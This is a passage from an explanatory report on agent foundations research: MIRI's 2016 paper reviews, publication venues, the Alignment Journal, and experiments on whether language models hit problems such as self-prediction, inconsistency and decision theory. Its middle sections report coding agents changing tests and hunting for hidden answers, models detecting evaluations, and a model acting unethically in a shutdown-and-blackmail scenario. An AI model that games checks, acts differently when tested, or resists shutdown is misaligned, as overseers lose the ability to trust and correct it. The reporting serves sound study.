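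Part of the disagreement was about whether good work should look difficult. In comments that Soares attached to his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that usable techniques for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded a complicated proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. On this view, saying that a graduate student could reproduce a result in two days is not much of a criticism, but if good work looks simple, an outsider has little way to tell a deep idea from a trivial one.

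MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. But it thought the reviewers had underrated papers that led directly to logical induction, and suggested that it might have explained the papers poorly or that their importance was hard to judge without more context.

### What the exercise can show

The exercise is good evidence that computer scientists are unimpressed by this kind of work for reasons besides haste. ICML gives a reviewer four weeks for five or six papers. At Dewey's rate of 100 hours per paper, five papers would take more than 12 full working weeks. Dewey had time, access to MIRI's staff and a strong interest in the subject, but he and his colleagues were still unconvinced.

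The exercise provides much less evidence about agent foundations as a whole. The published reviews cover three papers and include five outside reports in total. All five papers or results in the exercise were about logical uncertainty or reflective stability. The papers that have reached machine learning venues are mostly about embedded agency or decision theory, so the exercise tested the half of the field furthest from those venues.

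The selection also left out some of MIRI's strongest work. Soares had listed the grain of truth paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein among MIRI's top results and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good reception. It was not among the five selected, and UAI published it that year. The selection favoured newer staff, which made sense for deciding whether MIRI should hire more people but made the sample less representative of MIRI's best research.

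Logical induction had no outside review at first because MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw it presented. MIRI thought it was more impressive than its older work. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, citing as one reason a very positive review of logical induction by an outside machine learning researcher. The earlier reviews still count, but this one suggests that the verdict could have been different if different papers had been reviewed.

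### How the papers compare with what conferences reward

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and compares it with baselines, the best or simplest existing methods for the same task. A theoretical paper may do this without experiments, by proving that its method learns faster than earlier ones or needs weaker assumptions. A typical agent foundations paper instead defines a property that an ideal reasoner should have and proves that some procedure has it, often without giving the procedure's running time. There may be no earlier method to compare it with, because the property is new.

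Significance is probably the hardest of ICML's scored review criteria for an agent foundations paper to meet, because it depends on the paper's value to machine learning. The reviewers in 2016 raised similar concerns. One asked why anyone should want the properties that *Inductive Coherence* guarantees. Another thought it "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original question was how to reason without enough of it.

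Lacking a connection to a known problem is probably a bigger obstacle for these papers than lacking experiments. The outside reviewers asked for examples, efficient algorithms and comparisons with earlier work, all of which a purely theoretical paper can provide. None asked for experiments on neural networks. Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper had no practical algorithm, but it improved on the best earlier bound for how quickly an agent learns, so a reviewer could see what was new. Bell and colleagues started from learning methods that NeurIPS reviewers know.

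Finding a qualified reviewer is also difficult. If only about 20 people could have started Fallenstein and Kumar's project immediately, a conference that recruits reviewers mainly from its own authors is unlikely to have one of them available. Ordinary machine learning papers can also be assigned reviewers without the right expertise. Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), whose papers appear at a reinforcement learning conference, announced in October that it would accept submissions year-round, explaining that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, assignments depend on who is available and "not necessarily expertise". This probably affects unfamiliar papers more, because a reviewer from a neighbouring area has less relevant knowledge to judge them with.

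### Why researchers publish elsewhere

Researchers in agent foundations have long used online forums to reach the people most likely to use their work more quickly than they could through conferences. The Agent Foundations Forum dates from around 2015. According to EA Forum (2020), it was superseded by the Alignment Forum, which launched under its present name in October 2018. A forum post has no deadline or page limit, and its readers already know terms such as "Löbian obstacle". A conference paper on the same idea would need to introduce the subject to readers new to it, survey related research and explain why the idea matters to machine learning.

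MIRI's researchers were also not always well placed to write that paper. Soares admitted that the notation in *Asymptotic Convergence* was more unusual than it needed to be, because he and his co-authors were not "natives" of that subfield. Joining the subfield was not their goal either. He wrote that MIRI expected to have more effect on questions that did not suit established methods in computer science, and that it did the work at a nonprofit partly for this reason. If an ordinary machine learning researcher was likely to solve a problem, MIRI had less reason to work on it. This policy made its best results likely to look strange to conference reviewers.

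Secrecy became another reason in November 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, partly because it worried that the results could help others build powerful AI sooner. Nobody outside MIRI can say how many publishable papers this policy prevented. It did not stop all publication, since *Embedded Agency* came out that year and the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2019. The policy cannot explain why so few papers had reached machine learning conferences before 2018, or why researchers outside MIRI published so few there afterwards.

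The field lost more support in January 2024, when MIRI ranked research third among its priorities in a strategy update, behind policy and public communication. It had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time. By then, other groups were doing much of the published work, but they were small.

Few of these researchers seem to have academic posts in the subject. Vincent Conitzer, who runs a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, is one exception. Nobody seems to have counted the posts, so the size of the shortage is unclear. It probably matters because a professor who needs conference papers has much more reason to spend months adapting an idea for NeurIPS than a researcher at a nonprofit whose funders read the Alignment Forum. The professor also passes that skill on to doctoral students. Fallenstein and Kumar's outside reviewer thought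 universities could train a few people a year to do such work but mostly used that capacity for "more fashionable topics".

MIRI's reputation may have made recruitment harder. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Anonymous submission gives authors some protection from reviewers' prejudice, but it doesn't help recruit students who avoid the subject.

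### How much of the gap is rejection

Agent foundations has fewer conference papers than larger subjects mostly because it has fewer researchers. The yearly review listed 20 outputs in the field for the twelve months to November 2025. If researchers had turned all 20 into ICML submissions, and ICML had accepted them at its usual rate of 27%, it would have published about five, compared with the thousands of papers it accepts each year.

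Five a year is still more than the conferences have published. Between 2021 and 2025, NeurIPS accepted the two papers on Newcomb-like problems, the Self-AIXI paper and *The World Is Bigger!*, and clear examples are hard to find at ICML or ICLR. The remaining work must have been rejected, not submitted, or unsuitable for a conference, as many short forum posts are.

The papers are probably absent more because they weren't submitted than because they were rejected. MIRI sent much of its early work to other kinds of venue or released it only online. Direct evidence of rejection is scarce. A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory, but that isn't evidence about machine learning conferences. The closest evidence is Soares's remark that he expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble earlier ones from IJCAI, a large general AI conference.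 He expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct and fairly well written, but to wonder whether it was hard and what it was for. He did not say what IJCAI had decided.

The two causes are hard to separate, because researchers who expect a poor reception have less reason to submit. Soares gave each of the four written papers in the exercise at most a 25% chance of a good reception. If other researchers have made similar guesses, conference standards may be keeping out papers that no reviewer has seen.

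Acceptance rates would help explain the shortage. If conferences accepted agent foundations submissions about as often as others, the main cause would be that researchers submit few of them. If the acceptance rate were much lower, someone would have to check whether the rejected papers were worse or only less familiar to reviewers. ICLR publishes its rejected papers and their reviews, so someone could attempt this for at least one core venue, but no such count seems to exist.

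### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which opened to submissions in 2026, is partly an attempt to address these problems. Its forerunner was a set of conference proceedings meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the first issue contained nine workshop papers. For the second issue, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one.

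The Alignment Journal argues that machine learning conferences publish some strong alignment research but put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term understanding. It describes their reviewers as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". It also says that workshops don't provide the formal publications academic careers require, and that forums are fast but often only the most popular posts get a close reading from experts. The journal's founders offer no figures for this diagnosis, and they have an interest in it because it is their reason for starting the journal. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* independently supports the complaint about matching papers to reviewers, but not the one about capabilities.

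The Alignment Journal's standards differ most from a conference's in how they treat benchmarks. Under the journal's standards, a paper should make a claim that would still matter if one removed any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. Theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments all qualify, and experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. Its favoured topics include "decision theory, game theory, and agent foundations". The editors also seek impossibility results and accounts of formalisation attempts that failed for a clear reason. They decline, without review, most papers that only introduce a dataset or report better performance.

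An author could meet some of the 2016 objections more easily here. A paper must be correct, give insight into intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. An impractical algorithm could meet these criteria, but a proof with gaps or a result that no researcher had a reason to read could not.

Eight senior editors make the journal's scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy, whose draft was part of the 2016 exercise, and academics respected in machine learning, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. Among the seven advisers are Christiano, Conitzer, Hutter and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The journal can therefore draw on specialists in the subject as well as people whose approval would count outside it.

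The Alignment Journal expected to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. Writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses would earn another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with a summary, would earn $1,500. That might persuade a busy logician to spend several days on a proof, though the founders acknowledge that payment could cause disputes or look odd to other academics.

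MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that submissions were open. The journal then listed four papers under review, only two of which had reviewers. One extends a theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their world, a subject on which ICML has already published. The others deal with oversight by AI agents that may themselves be misaligned, the danger of pursuing an imperfect version of human values, and the limits of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None is mainly about logical uncertainty or reflective stability.

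Even if the journal attracts such papers, the number at machine learning conferences may not rise. The journal does not allow its papers to be published in another journal or at a conference, so NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cannot accept them.

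## Whether present AI systems run into these problems

Experiments on language models and on agents built from them provide some evidence on whether machine learning systems run into the four problems. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It needs careful interpretation because a system may fail for the reason the theory gives, or it may do something similar for a simpler reason, in which case ordinary engineering may be enough to fix it.

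### Coding agents that look for the answer

Developers train coding agents largely by trial and error on real software projects. The agent receives a project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, proposes its own fix, and earns a reward if hidden tests pass. Like Emmy, the agent may be able to reach whatever determines its score, because that can be on the computer it is using. The benchmark ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. According to *Truthgate* (2026), leading models often pass them anyway, for example by changing the tests.

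*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. To keep the models from finding the answers, Gui ran them in a sealed environment with no internet access and no trace of later versions of the project. Nearly every model still went looking. Most began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for a later fix, and then the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests. These searches were rare on the easier problems.

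Some of these searches may have been innocent. Gui did not count routine browsing of a project's history, or cases where a model reproduced a fix it remembered from training, but did put inspecting the installed software in the most serious category. One task was to repair a failure to link to an outside library, and an engineer doing that would naturally check which libraries were installed.

Gui attributes the cheating to a shortcut the models learned. If earlier training environments had leaked their answers, looking for leaks would have earned rewards. A system could learn this habit without a model of itself. AIXI could learn it too, because it would treat a leaked answer as part of its environment. The agent and its scoring are part of the same world, as embedded agency assumes, but the cheating does not come from the difficulty of modelling a world that contains the modeller.

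Some evidence supports the view that the cheating is an ordinary fault that better training will fix. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on example solutions, 1% of which cheated, went on to cheat severely during trial-and-error training. Cleaner data might help a lot. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that cheating fell over time among Anthropic's Claude reasoning models. However, it could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks, and Gui's results a year later fit that explanation.

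### Models that recognise a test

A system that can tell when someone is testing it has some idea of its own place in the world. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six language models. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the classifier picked out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

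Telling tests from real use doesn't always take much understanding. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Labelling every coding session as real and every chat as a test would be right 62% of the time. But models sometimes recognise much more than the format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out exactly what a test of its alignment was for.

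Unlike AIXI, language models can consider the possibility that someone is examining their software, probably because the text they learn from includes a great deal about language models. This creates a practical problem for testers, who can't assume that good behaviour in a test will carry over to real use.

### Models as predictors of themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, builds a theory of agency on one such case. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial and still behaved unethically. When it thought it was being evaluated, it behaved unethically about 25% of the time. It tended to behave well if it thought the scenario was a trap, and worse if it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation.

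The post explains this by treating a language model as a predictor with no goals of its own. In one scenario, an AI is about to be deleted and has material it could use for blackmail. On this account, the model continues with whatever fits the story best, and Gemini's recorded reasoning includes the remark "This perfectly fits the scenario."

Training also rewards a model for anticipating what people want, including what they expect of the model, so a good predictor comes to predict itself. On this account, an action is a belief that comes true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that is probable and depends on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" qualifies, but "the sun will rise" does not, because the predictor's actions don't affect it. The resulting agent resembles the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues, but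 without rewards. The account does not yet have a full mathematical model, but the post suggests starting from logical induction, where the traders would be parts of the predictor and their budgets would represent its biases.

Gemini's behaviour is weak evidence for this theory, because a model whose training had rewarded it for playing along with fictional scenarios would do the same. The post also cites an experiment that bears more directly on embedded agency, because it varied an AI assistant's picture of itself, which AIXI lacks. The assistant had to choose between taking a harmful action and letting its operators shut it down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing the goal its operators had given it.

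Emmy would have to predict her own decisions, and language models have partial success at predicting theirs. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting, for example, whether they would refuse a question or find it difficult. The paper points out that a language model can't run itself to see what it would do. But *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues) found that when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, the model predicted its new behaviour.

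*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 models and 7,000 altered versions of questions about health, business and ethics. A model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting how it would answer the altered question than an explanation from another model, even a stronger one. Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading. Embedded agency could explain why the models' self-knowledge is incomplete, but a simpler explanation is that developers seldom train for it.

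### Betting against a model's forecasts

Researchers have tested language models' probabilities with bets, much as logical induction does. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which appeared at ICLR in 2025, asked models to forecast real events and then asked about logically related ones. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers, in a market whose prices move as the trader buys. If a model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, this profit is

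−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

It is zero if both are 50% and about 0.01 if they are 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed often:

| Rule | Failures on questions from forecasting sites | Failures on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
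| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 18% |
| A and B add up to the same as "A or B" and "A and B" | 65% | 57% |

On the questions from forecasting sites, the average profit from a claim and its negation was 0.07. A model that gave the claim a probability of 50% and the negation 75% would allow that much profit.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that all 15 models they tested gave inconsistent probabilities. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one example, a model gave 40% to a modest fall, 38.33% to a modest rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so if the model's probabilities are used as prices, a trader can buy the two separate bets, sell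 the combined bet, and make 3.3 cents per dollar of payout, whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked across all the bets ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. The profit rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times larger.

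Newer models still have this problem. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and preferences on philosophical questions and similar topics. For example, one copy of a model might give the probability of A and another copy the probability of "A and B", which should be no higher. In August 2026 even the best scores were well below full consistency.

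Most of these failures are more basic than the ones that logical uncertainty is about. A distant digit of π may take too long to compute, but it is immediately clear that the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar put most of their questions in separate sessions, so a model couldn't see its earlier answers, and people who answered such questions months apart would contradict themselves too. The results also don't show that a model violates the logical induction criterion, which allows any finite number of such mistakes.

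The theory fits present AI systems better when they handle large sets of related claims. Checking whether such a set is consistent is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works. Any limited reasoner will therefore leave some inconsistencies. In Andrews and Sarkar's data, inconsistency grew with the number of logical links between claims.

Training can remove the simplest inconsistencies, though not always in a useful way. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models against an adversary that looked for profitable bets. The profit available from betting on claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded calibration fixed this. In a larger model, however, near-perfect consistency came with near-total confidence on most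 questions, which makes consistency easy to achieve.

Dragonevskiy also argues that some inconsistencies come from learning to predict text, so more data and bigger models won't remove them. Suppose half of all writers accept a claim and half reject it, and each group writes 60% of its text in its own style and 40% in the other's. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a 60% probability when the question is in the first group's style and 40% when it is in the second's. A trader can then buy a $1 bet on the claim at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, but the style of a user's question isn't evidence about whether the claim is true.

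### Answers to Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that became the benchmark DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have correct answers and another 130 measure which decision theory's recommendations a model favours. Random guessing scores 40% on the first group. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, so the best models have little trouble reasoning about these problems.

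Most leading models also favour one-boxing. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 and found that they one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) Functional decision theory gives the same answers. But the models may be repeating what they have read. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* pointed out that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but not among philosophers.

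The choices models make in games are harder to explain as repetition. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of these switched completely between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often giving the causal argument that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

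The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, so those that cooperated apparently did so for the same reason as Meulemans and colleagues' self-predicting agent. The wording also affected their choices. Three models cooperated at least sometimes when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which gave them little evidence about the other player.

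These games are realistic for language models, since thousands of copies of one model may be running at once. The models' answers also split much as philosophers' answers do. This split shows disagreement about what is rational more than a failure by the models, unless one has already decided which theory is right.

### Training a model against its copies

An experiment from August 2026 produced the kind of failure that Bell and colleagues had proved for simple learners. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their price. If both hold, each earns 1 point, and if both slash, each earns 0. If only one slashes, that vendor earns 2 and the other loses 1.

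At each step, the model made 16 attempts at the same problem. The researchers scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced attempts that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 attempts hold and four slash. Each attempt that holds meets 11 that hold and four that slash, so it scores 7/15, or about 0.47. Each attempt that slashes meets 12 that hold and three that slash, so it scores 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes slashing more common. This continues until every attempt slashes and scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had held.

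The change spread beyond the games. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 of its answers moved from evidential to causal and only two moved the other way. It agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

The training compares individual actions, as it did for Bell and colleagues' learners, even though all the players share one policy and change together. The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on such close imitations of the twin dilemma, and that the pressure would probably be weaker in more general settings. They also think further training might easily reverse the effect. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a modern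 language model, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

### Programs that language models write for each other

Language models can also play the program games that game theorists had studied only with programs written by people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

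They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. Between matches, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often close to tit-for-tat, which doesn't need the opponent's code. Repeated play can support this kind of cooperation even between players who know nothing about each other's programs. FairBot's cooperation, by contrast, comes from a proof about the opponent's code and works in a single round.

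Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. The type with no instruction about deception always won that game. These results are useful evidence about how models compete, but they do not show that models run into Löb's theorem or need it to cooperate.

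### Checks on a successor

AI systems can now do much of the work of building their successors. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, designed RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models also help assess other models. Claude Opus 5 compared passages of Kimi's reasoning in the experiment on twin dilemmas, and GPT-4o classified the strategies in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games.

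The Löbian obstacle does not arise in this work, because nobody asks a model to prove that its successor is safe. Companies run tests and then make a judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the company's pre-release tests and rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. METR also tested these models.

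As with the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests measure the successor's performance only on the tasks they include, and passing them is weaker evidence if the successor can tell tests from real use. Soares and Fallenstein described a similar problem in 2014, in which an agent rewriting itself has to trust a system whose decisions it can't check individually. At present, people and companies are the ones who have this problem.

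Attitudes also change from one model to the next. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes Anthropic's finding that its more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 strongly rejected descriptions of itself that emphasised its values or personhood, whereas earlier GPT models had preferred such descriptions to being called a mechanism. The developers' training caused these changes, perhaps unintentionally, and more training could presumably reverse them. Because the models did not choose the changes, neither is a failure of reflective stability in the strict sense. Such changes would become the problem the theory describes if models, rather than people, decided which ones to accept.

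## Whether a formal theory would help

Even if future AI systems do run into these problems, for example because models begin to decide which changes to accept in their successors, a mathematical theory of agents might not make those systems safer. It might apply only to agents that nobody builds, or it might arrive too late. Supporters of agent foundations also disagree about how the theory is meant to help, so an objection that defeats one supporter's argument may not apply to another's.

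### Four ways it might help

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguished four cases for the research. ("Highly reliable agent design" was another of MIRI's names for its original line of work.)

The most modest case for the research, incidental utility, is that it produces some useful knowledge, whether or not other safety research would produce more. Wei Dai, who proposed an early form of updateless decision theory, argued that studying decision theory would help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. Bell and colleagues' work is now a fair example, since the drift towards two-boxing they found in simple learners resembles what later happened to Kimi K2.6.

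A more ambitious argument is "deconfusion". On this view, nobody clearly understands what agents, goals or counterfactuals are, and clarifying these concepts would help designers notice and avoid mistakes, even if it never led to an exact theory. Yudkowsky compared aligning advanced AI without this understanding to sending a rocket to the Moon without calculus or Newton's laws. Critics reply that machine learning experiments also clear up confusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, further objects that an inexact theory can't support a long chain of reasoning. Rice and Manheim illustrate what an exact theory would allow with economics, where economists tried to work up from individual preferences to markets and then to inflation and growth. Each stage could build on the one before only if the earlier stage was accurate enough.

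Others hope for a theory exact enough to build an agent from scratch, so that its designers would understand how it reasons. Rice and Manheim call this precise specification, and Abram Demski expects people to manage it eventually. The most demanding use of a theory would be to predict roughly how any agent will behave, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is working towards this and compares it to statistical mechanics. In principle, physicists could calculate everything about a gas from the laws that govern its particles, but in practice they need a theory of the whole.

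Rice and Manheim express the difference between the last two cases in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, while prediction requires one that makes it true for all of them. They then set out what someone has to believe to make this research a top priority:

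- AI safety matters.
- Safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed.
- At least one of the following is true: an inexact theory would help to align advanced AI; an exact theory exists and would help; or a theory can predict the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

Many people who accept the first of these beliefs reject the second. They can still support some work on agent foundations, because it could be incidentally useful even if other research succeeds. How companies now build AI also affects which case is most plausible. As long as they train large networks, a blueprint for a different kind of agent has little use, but clearer concepts or a general method of prediction could apply to the systems they already have.

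### Definitions that survive optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth tried to explain why exact definitions matter, though he judged that the essay mostly failed to convey the intuition. He starts from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In his example, Soviet planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes, and it produces huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they reward total weight instead, it produces a few heavy lumps of steel.

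Suppose a company asks people to label outcomes as good or bad and trains an AI to bring about the good ones. Where the labellers are easy to fool, the AI learns to produce outcomes that only look good. It may also learn a goal that agrees with the labels during training but not elsewhere. Both faults are hard to see at first and get worse as the AI becomes better at optimising.

Wentworth argues that some measures don't break down. Engineers may worry that a device's radio emissions will reveal its internal signals, and require the two to have zero correlation. This is not enough. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the emission is its square. The correlation is exactly zero, but anyone who picks up an emission of 0 knows that the signal was 0. The engineers should instead require zero mutual information, which is

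I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum covers every combination of signal x and emission y. In the example, this comes to about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if the signal and the emission are statistically independent, and then no analysis of the emissions, however clever, can reveal anything about the signal.

Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name", and wants one for each of the concepts that make up agency, such as optimisation, goals and world models. To test a candidate, he proposes that researchers show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. The logical induction criterion does well on the mathematical part, since many desirable properties follow from it, but it has not passed the experimental part because the algorithm is far too slow to run.

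Even a perfect definition protects only against what it covers. A device that leaks nothing by radio might reveal its signals through its power use. Similarly, an AI might satisfy a formal definition of accepting correction while resisting it in a way the definition doesn't cover. Wentworth also acknowledges that people can succeed without such definitions. Competition and reputation gave customers decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But people got markets and encryption badly wrong many times first, and he doubts they will get as many attempts with advanced AI.

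### If deep learning gets there first

When Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research in 2016, its technical advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing risk, though some thought it could be beneficial. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI by about 2036. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so that scenario now looks like the most likely one.

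In 2017, Daniel Dewey estimated that even if the theory matured and researchers did little other safety work, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI in time. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other safety research. As Rice and Manheim explain, he questioned whether even an exact theory would help. AIXI was already a nearly complete mathematical description of an agent, but it did not seem applicable to real systems. Such a description might require too much computation to use, or its concepts might not fit how a trained network works. For example, researchers might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor without learning anything about how the network will fail.

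Dewey thought it more promising to train AI to reason from human examples and feedback. Companies have since relied heavily on both, so he was right that this approach would suit the systems people built. But it has not made those systems reliably safe, as the coding agents that search for hidden answers show. Dewey also wanted someone to keep funding agent foundations, because he thought a 10% chance was worth pursuing and few others were likely to fund or do the research.

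He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, and blamed philosophers' lack of interest in the field on social and communication problems. He took AI researchers' lack of interest more seriously, as evidence against the work, partly because the reviewers of MIRI's papers had mostly understood their purpose.

Soares replied that small choices early in a design can cause lasting trouble. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that mishandle the marker can read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, and the choice was still causing security flaws decades later. The example supports his point about early choices, but it is weaker evidence for the value of deep theory, because storing the length was an ordinary alternative.

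Soares's other argument was stronger. He pointed out that machine learning already uses basic theory from Thomas Bayes, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. Researchers use Bayesian reasoning to justify and assess practical methods that don't follow it exactly, and he hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. Any system that reasons realistically about the world will be uncertain about what follows from its knowledge, so he thought understanding this uncertainty would help with many kinds of failure. He did not expect each research problem to correspond to a particular disaster.

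*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that MIRI itself moved away from the area because of doubts about timing. That assessment could change if the research became much faster.

### Whether there is a simple theory to find

An exact theory of agency is possible only if agency follows simple laws. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called the belief in such laws "rationality realism" and rejected it at the time. Paul Christiano also thought there were reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy".

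Ngo has since changed his mind. Commenting on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a defence of the field, he wrote that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism. He also wanted researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Cole Wyeth, an agent foundations researcher who studied joint AIXI with Hutter, takes the sceptical side. His *We are confused about agency* (2026) discusses the common slogan in its title. He is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word, because statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already supply many of the necessary concepts. Agency may be like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of mechanisms. Wyeth thinks the standard theory of maximising expected utility works well for ideal agents, but he doesn't expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited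 computing power.

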